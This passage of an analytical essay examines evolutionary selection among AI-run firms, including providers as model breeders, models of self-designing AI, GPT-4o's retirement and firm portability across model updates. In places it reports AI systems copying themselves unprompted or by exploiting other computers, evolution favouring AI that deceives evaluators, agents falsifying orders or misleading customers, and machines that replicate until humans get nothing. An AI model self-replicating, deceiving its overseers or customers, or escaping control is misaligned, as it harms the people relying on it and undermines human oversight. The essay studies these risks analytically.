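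The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July with *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but thinks the three researchers overstate how close it is. His view builds on *The Selfish Machine*, his 2025 paper with Simon Friederich, which argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as foresighted agents direct it more. People choose which AI systems to develop, and they may choose docile ones even in a ruthless market. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

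Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked from outward behaviour for millennia without understanding genes. This is a fair reply to the charge that such breeding can't work, but a weaker answer to the worry about rare failures, because a fault in a hosted model can reach every customer, while a dog that bites harms the people around it.

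AI-run firms partly fit both scenarios. The provider decides which versions of the model exist and who may use them, as a breeder would. But an owner or authorised agent can copy a firm's records at any time, and competition in the market determines which firms last. A population of firms could therefore resemble an ecosystem, even though the model they run on is bred. An agent in such a firm can't copy the hosted weights, so the self-copying experiments don't apply directly, though it can copy the firm's own layer and open another account.

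Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, address part of this gap. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but want measurable thresholds for when a deployed system needs controls, and an assessment of both the model and the agentic system around it. For the poster shops, assessors could check who can open a daughter shop, how closely it copies the parent, and whether its success affects how many further copies appear.

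### The provider as breeder

Providers learn from their customers. Suppose a provider has two candidates for its next model and lets some poster shops try each. Shops on candidate A send 5 per cent more requests, so the provider releases A to everyone and builds the next version from it. The candidates differed, one left a successor, and the successor keeps much of what made it popular. Selection has acted on the models rather than the shops, which served as the test environment.

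No documented case shows a provider training a model directly on its customers' revenue. The closest is OpenAI's use of ChatGPT users' ratings in training the flattering GPT-4o. Unlike a dog breeder, who picks from the litter, a provider designs much of the variation itself and can merge several changes in a single version. With only a few large providers, there are very few model lines to choose from, so one company's mistake or good idea can outweigh any steady trend.

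To the extent that the provider acts as a breeder, its interests determine which traits spread. A provider that charges by the token earns more from longer answers, but the firms paying it prefer short ones. Firms could then copy prompts that produce short answers while the provider keeps models that write long ones, so the two would select in opposite directions. Competition between providers limits this, because firms can switch.

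Firm failures may also affect the model. A shop that closes stops sending requests, rating answers and paying bills, so the provider's data and income come mostly from surviving shops. If strict shops survive longer, a model trained on customer data will be trained increasingly on data from strict shops, and the next version may be stricter for every shop, including generous ones. A trait favoured by selection among firms would then spread through an update rather than by inheritance from parent firm to daughter firm.

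### A tree of self-designing programs

Two mathematical models describe AI populations under selection, and a provider-pushed update breaks an assumption in each. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI programs that design their successors. The possible programs form a tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, and people decide how much computing power its successors receive, which is its fitness. In each generation,

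new amount of program n = sum over all parents m of (probability that m designs n) × (fitness of m) × (amount of m).

Each program appears at only one point in the tree, and the population never returns to an earlier one.

Fitness can fall in this model, for example if every program designs a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and η-locking holds. This condition means that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy produces only exact copies of itself, with the same fitness. Locked copies preserve the best design found so far even if other successors are worse, and the fittest locked lines eventually outgrow everything else.

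A firm that rents its model can't make a locked copy. It can freeze its own layer, but an update to the model will still change how well that layer performs, in the original and all its copies at once. Suppose strict shops have a fitness of 1.2 and generous shops 0.8, all of them copy themselves perfectly, and each update swaps the two values. If updates are equally spaced, both types shrink over the long run, by an average factor of √(1.2 × 0.8), or about 0.98, per generation. The strict shops' share rises and falls but never settles, even though inheritance is perfect.

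Harris points out that a lineage grows only through its own members' success. A trait can also become more common when programs without it produce descendants that have it, which he calls immigration. An update spreads a trait without any new descendants, because it gives the trait to firms that already exist.

Harris's model fits the provider's side better. A provider that keeps its old weights has something like a locked copy, which let OpenAI restore the earlier GPT-4o. A firm with its own open-weight model has one too. Another of Harris's results applies to the provider as breeder. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, evolution will favour deception as well as real ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. A provider that selected models by completed orders would be harder to mislead than one that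 used thumbs-up ratings, though agents can falsify orders as well.

### A market in which a few machines vary

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices can restrain machines that promote their own kind. In their model economy, machines produce consumption goods and more machines. Each machine's software contains a number, h, that sets how much of its output goes into new machines, and consumers get the rest. New machines carry the same software, so a machine with a higher h leaves more copies and less for people to consume.

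If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for machines that put too much into copying themselves, and those machines die out. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of a machine's performance, however accurate, the efficient economy becomes unstable. For smaller deviations towards copying, the advantage in copying shrinks in proportion, but the penalty from prices shrinks much faster. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a deviation of size d brings an advantage of d and a penalty of 20d². A deviation of 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so prices stop it from spreading. A deviation of 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.002, so it spreads. The only stable outcome in the model is a catastrophe in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

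Ely and Szentes test stability by letting a small number of machines change slightly. Suppose one machine in 1,000 makes 1.05 new machines per period and the rest make one each. If price changes don't stop this growth, its descendants take 142 periods to outnumber the others. A provider-pushed update could give the same software to 600 machines in one period. The software would not have to spread from a few machines, and most of the efficient machines that would have competed with it would be gone.

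Updates can also interrupt the spread. If the provider restores the correct software after 50 periods, the deviant line has grown to only about 11 machines, and the spread has to start again. But this works only if the provider controls the part that deviates. If a firm's own instructions tell its agents to spend everything on copies, a new model may follow them just as closely. Ely and Szentes show why buyers have trouble noticing small deviations, and a provider might too. A routine update could accidentally remove some deviations or introduce new ones.

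### Correction and common error

A provider's power to update many firms at once also matters for keeping people in control of them. Suppose agents in 600 shops gradually start to mislead customers about delivery times. If the habit comes from the model, one update can correct all 600 without anyone having to find each shop or persuade its owner. Selection would remove the habit only if dishonest shops lost business, and some might prosper.

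Shops that share a model also share its faults. Suppose each of the 600 shops has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. About six fail in a typical year, and more than 15 almost never do. If instead a yearly update has a 1 per cent chance of making all 600 fail together, the average is still six a year, but most years have no failures and about one in a hundred has 600. When every shop fails, customers can't turn to a neighbouring shop, and the neighbour's records no longer show how a healthy shop behaves.

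Correcting a drift is harder for a provider than introducing a fault. To correct a drift, someone at the provider has to notice it, decide that it is wrong and find a change that works under hundreds of different prompts. A faulty update requires none of these steps and may even pass the provider's tests, as the flattering GPT-4o update did. Correction also tends to be incomplete, because notes that agents wrote under the bad model stay in the shops' memory files and pass to their daughter shops.

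A provider can limit shared errors by sending an update to 60 of the 600 shops two weeks before the rest. If a fault appears in that time, the other 540 shops avoid it. But if the update corrects an error that misleads customers, those 540 shops keep misleading them for two more weeks. Two weeks may also be too short to find and fix a fault, since Anthropic took thirty days to deploy a fix for its routing error in 2025. Letting shops pin a version involves the same trade-off, because they can then decline good updates as well as bad ones. For ordinary updates, a staggered release seems better, since waiting does little harm and the provider can compare firms on the old and new versions. For a known and serious danger, getting the fix to every firm quickly matters more.

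Even a fast and well-tested correction reaches only firms that still rent the provider's model. A firm whose owner has moved it to an open-weight model keeps its habits, good or bad, and can pass its records and model to its daughter firms. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for complete control over reproduction, which would have to cover those firms too. Boudry supports a narrower measure on which the two sides agree, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

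## Selection for firms that can survive a change of model

Most firms that rent a model will keep renting, and each update will hurt some of them more than others. If the firms that lose least can pass on whatever protected them, repeated updates will select for portability, which is how well a firm keeps working after its model changes.

### Why daughters can inherit portability

Suppose two poster shops use the same model and earn the same amount, but one is tuned to that model and the other is portable. The tuned shop's owner wrote its instructions by trial and error around the model's habits. They don't mention a refund limit, because the model happened to refuse late refunds without one, and the program that forwards orders to the printer accepts only the exact layout the model produces. The portable shop's instructions state the thirty-day limit, and a small program checks the purchase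 date before paying a refund. The shop stores the model's name in a single settings file and keeps old refund requests with their correct answers for testing. After an update, the tuned shop may grant late refunds for weeks while its orders fail, whereas the portable shop's owner will probably find any fault the next morning.

Most real software is like the tuned shop. In 94 per cent of the migrations that Kim examined, programmers had to edit the source code because the model's name was written into it, and in 26 per cent they had to change the name in three or more files. Some programs also hid the failure. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was retired.

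The portable shop's portability comes entirely from its own layer, so a daughter shop gets it by copying that layer. Updates are also unlikely to turn portability into a handicap. One update may make generous refunds unprofitable and the next may make them profitable again, so the effects of selection on refund policy can cancel out. But any update puts a firm that works with only one model at risk. Selection for portability could therefore build up over a series of updates that kept reversing selection for strict refund policies.

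### Growth over many updates

An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen. It starts with 100 tuned firms and 100 portable ones. In a period without an update, the number of tuned firms, including daughter firms, grows by a factor of 1.5. The number of portable firms grows by a factor of 1.3, because they give up some tricks that work with only one model. In a period with an update, the number of tuned firms is multiplied by 0.4 and the number of portable firms by 0.9.

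After two ordinary periods there are 225 tuned firms and 169 portable ones. An update then reduces the tuned firms to 90, fewer than at the start, and the portable ones to 152.

For k ordinary periods and one update, the total growth factors are

tuned: 1.5ᵏ × 0.4

portable: 1.3ᵏ × 0.9.

The geometric mean is the constant factor per period that would produce such a total. Over n periods, it is the nth root of the total. For the tuned firms above, it is the cube root of 0.90, or about 0.97, a loss of about 3 per cent a period. The ordinary average of their three factors, (1.5 + 1.5 + 0.4)/3, is about 1.13, which would wrongly suggest growth.

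| Ordinary periods per update | Tuned: total growth | Portable: total growth | Tuned: geometric mean | Portable: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 2.57 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 3.34 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 15.4 | 9.5 | 1.31 | 1.25 |

Tuned firms outgrow portable ones when there are six or more ordinary periods per update, because (1.5/1.3)ᵏ reaches 0.9/0.4 between k = 5 and k = 6. If a period lasts four weeks, portable firms do better when updates come every 24 weeks or more often, and tuned firms do better when updates are rarer. OpenAI moved the alias chat-latest to a new model about every six weeks in 2026, so firms on that alias would be under selection for portability. Pinning each version for a year would weaken that selection, because with twelve ordinary periods per update, tuned firms would grow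 by a factor of 52 and portable ones by 21.

Even with frequent updates, the population changes slowly. With two ordinary periods per update, the ratio of portable to tuned firms grows by a factor of 1.69 from one update to the next. If portable firms start at 10 per cent of the population, they need nine updates to reach 90 per cent, or about two years with four-week periods.

### Bet-hedging in varying environments

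Biologists use the geometric mean for the same reason. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that reproduction is multiplicative, so one very bad generation reduces everything that follows. When conditions vary between generations, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean, and a lineage can gain in the long run by reducing variation in its success.

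*Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a bet-hedger as a type that has lower average fitness than its rival but wins because its fitness varies less. Portability fits this definition only for some update schedules. With four ordinary periods per update, portability is bet-hedging, because the tuned firms have the higher arithmetic mean (1.28 against 1.22) but the portable firms have the higher geometric mean. With two, the portable firms lead on both measures, so they give up nothing on average, while with six or more the tuned firms lead on both.

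*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) uses the term "conservative bet-hedging" for strategies that reduce the variation in each individual's fitness but also lower the average. The closest biological match to the example is in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, which describes strategies that compete poorly in moderate conditions but spread because they cope better with occasional extremes.

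A lineage can also hedge without making any single firm more portable. In diversifying bet-hedging, members of a lineage differ from one another, so a bad event doesn't affect them all. Suppose a lineage of tuned firms is spread evenly over five providers, each of which updates in a different one of five periods, and keeps the spread even by opening more new daughters wherever it has just lost firms. In each period, a fifth of the firms shrink to 0.4 of their number and the rest multiply by 1.5, so the lineage grows by a factor of 1.28 per period and 3.44 over all five. If all its firms rented from one provider, it would grow by a factor of only 2.03, less than the 2.57 of the portable firms. In this case, much of the harm comes from the update reaching the whole lineage at once. The calculation assumes that the owner can tune a daughter to another provider's model at no extra cost.

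The geometric mean is a less reliable guide in small populations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a study of two types whose geometric means differed by roughly 0.01, in which the type more likely to take over the population changed at a size of about 100. The geometric means of the tuned and portable firms differ by about that much when there are six ordinary periods per update. A small lineage can also die out before its long-run average matters. If a tuned lineage has three firms and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of closing after an update, all three close about one time in five.

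### Finnish newspapers and the risk of change

Hannan and Freeman's claim that an organisation puts itself at risk by changing its core has some support from older industries. *Resetting The Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) used statistical models to study the timing of changes and failures among 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, but the extra risk declined over time. A change also made another of the same type more likely for a while. These effects depended on when in its life the newspaper changed.

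If AI-run firms follow the same pattern, the spacing of updates would also matter. A firm whose model changes once a year could recover fully between updates, but one whose model changes every two months might face a new change before the extra risk from the last had faded. Portable firms would then benefit from both a smaller initial shock and a quicker recovery.

The newspapers are an imperfect guide, though, because a newspaper usually decides whether and when to change. One that is already losing readers may change in desperation and fail anyway, which makes change look more dangerous than it is. A healthy newspaper may wait until it can withstand the disruption, which makes change look safer than it is. An update reaches weak and strong firms alike, so its effect on survival would in one respect be easier to measure.

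A firm may also lose fewer customers to rivals after a model update than a newspaper does after changing its format. The newspaper's rivals can carry on as before, but many of the firm's rivals have the same trouble in the same week. However, a newspaper's editors choose a change they expect to suit their paper, while a provider doesn't design its update for any particular poster shop.

Barnett and Carroll (1995), in *Modeling Internal Organizational-Change*, separate how an organisation changes (the process) from what it changes into (the content). The tuned and portable firms in the example receive the same new model, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.9 comes from the process. The content may benefit both firms if the new model is better and raises their growth in later periods. Barnett and Carroll also call the evidence on the causes and consequences of organisational change fragmentary and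 occasionally contradictory, so the newspaper results give reason to expect some extra closures after updates but can't be used to estimate how many.

### GPT-4o and the companions that users moved

The best-documented attempts to carry a character from one hosted model to another involve chatbot companions. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Business customers kept it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI, and some versions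 remained in the API.

Some of the protesters had built their work around GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for practical purposes, and about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

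Others moved their companions to other platforms. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) describes a user who moved a companion called Rowan to Anthropic's Claude after the August removal and then published a guide for others. The user also connected a separate voice service, because Claude had no equivalent of GPT-4o's voice mode. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* describes a woman named Rae who moved hers to a platform she had created. She found the new version felt different, like someone back from a long trip.

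None of these users had GPT-4o's weights, so they must have moved text, such as saved chats and descriptions of the character. Their accounts are good evidence that a person can move a character held in text to another model and still recognise it. They are weaker evidence of how much of the character survives, because the only judges were people who badly wanted the move to succeed. PC Gamer also found that most such accounts linked to books, subscription pages or other things to buy, so some of these users had a commercial reason to report success.

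The wider movement was less confident that anything could replace GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 per cent mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to move. But the hashtag belongs to a campaign to keep the model, so people who had moved happily had little reason to use it.

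In October 2026 some campaigners were still asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. One proposed that the company publish the model's weights without its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). With the weights, users could run the original model and would not need to make their companions work on other models.

People did all the work of moving these companions, from choosing the new model and copying the text to deciding whether the result was close enough. Anthropic and Andon Labs likewise chose the replacement models for Project Vend's shop. None of the documented AI-run firms has changed models by itself. To do so, a firm's agents would have to notice the retirement announcement, open an account with another provider, test the firm's records on the new model and switch before the old one went offline.

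### Costs, shared tools and human owners

Portability may reduce a firm's growth between updates by more than it saves when an update comes. How much growth a firm can give up without falling behind the tuned firms depends on how often updates come. With two ordinary periods per update, the portable firms could stop growing between updates and still match the tuned firms, because 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.9 equals 0.90. With nine, they would have to grow by a factor of about 1.37 in each ordinary period to match the tuned firms, which grow by 1.5, so even a modest reduction in growth would leave them behind.

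A system can sometimes be moved to a new model with almost no extra work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The original prompt worked "surprisingly well" on other models, and none of the rewritten prompts tested on one candidate was clearly better. The team expected the main replacement, Qwen3-32B, to at least match the old quality at lower cost. But the system answers only from documents supplied with each question, which is probably easier to carry over to a new model than the judgement needed to run a shop. Two candidate models also failed because they couldn't reliably produce the output format the product required.

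Another objection is that every firm could buy the same migration tools. If a tool raised the tuned firms' factor in an update period from 0.4 to 0.9, they would beat the portable firms on every schedule, since they grow faster between updates. Selection for portability would stop, because firms would no longer differ in how well they survived updates. The tool would be another component that many firms rent from the same supplier. Tursio's migration procedure could spread similarly. The procedure is to run tests on the new model, fix the prompts that fail with the help of a written guide, and test again. The guides for moving companions are also available to strangers, so such knowledge would not be limited to a firm's own descendants.

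Having a tool doesn't guarantee that a firm uses it in time. Only 3 per cent of the migrations in Kim's data were in programs that already sent their requests through an intermediate layer, which lets a programmer switch models with fewer changes. These programs usually needed smaller edits than other programs that used agents, but 70 per cent of their migrations still came after the shutdown date, about the same as for programs without the layer. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement also tended to migrate late, though their typical delay was shorter, 22 days instead of 45. Firms with the same tools could therefore still differ in whether they instruct an agent to check for retirements every night, and daughters can inherit that instruction.

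Human owners may also make the choice, as a team at Verint did, considering only models that had passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. Kim found that 43 per cent of the edits carried a tag naming an AI coding assistant as co-author, but the tag doesn't show who decided to migrate or who picked the new model. Selection can still occur when humans are involved, because Lewontin's conditions don't specify where a trait comes from. If an owner writes a portable set of instructions and daughters copy it, the lineage inherits portability, but daughters have nothing to inherit from the shops' records if she keeps the know-how in her head and repairs each of her fifty shops by hand. An owner who rescues every failing shop with more money also removes the difference in survival that selection depends on.

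If none of these objections is decisive, the spread of portable firms could also make selection on other traits, such as refund policy, more effective. A firm's success would depend more on the instructions, tests and records that daughters inherit, and less on the habits of one rented model, so daughters would resemble their parents more closely across updates. However, a firm may be portable only because its work is so simple that any model can do it. Its written records would then give it little advantage over rivals, and selection would have little else to act on.

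### Data on firm survival across retirements

Kim's study is the nearest thing to a test, but it follows repairs to software rather than the survival of firms. A project enters the data only if someone edits the code and names the retired model in the accompanying message. Abandoned projects are under-represented, although they may be the ones that coped worst. A study of selection would need to list the firms before a retirement and follow all of them, including those that close without a trace in any public code. For each firm it would need:

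- the model and version it used, and the date on which that model changed;
- a portability score from before the change, for example the drop in the firm's results when its standard requests go to a substitute model;
- its growth between updates, to show what portability costs;
- its closing date, if it closed, and whether an owner had put in new money;
- its parent and daughters, with the daughters' own portability scores;
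- who carried out the migration: the firm's agents, its owner or an outside supplier.

If updates select for portability, firms with low portability scores should close more often after an update than firms with high scores on the same model, and the gap should be smaller among firms whose provider changed nothing. Daughter firms should also have scores close to their parents'. A rise in the average score wouldn't be enough on its own to show selection, because surviving firms may have rewritten their instructions after a bad experience, which the Price equation counts as transmission rather than selection. Copying one firm into versions tuned to the old model and portable versions before an announced retirement would help separate portability from other advantages, such as a richer owner.

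The number of firms a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If 90 per cent of tuned firms and 95 per cent of portable firms survive an update, a study needs roughly 430 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Andon Labs' test had only fifteen businesses.
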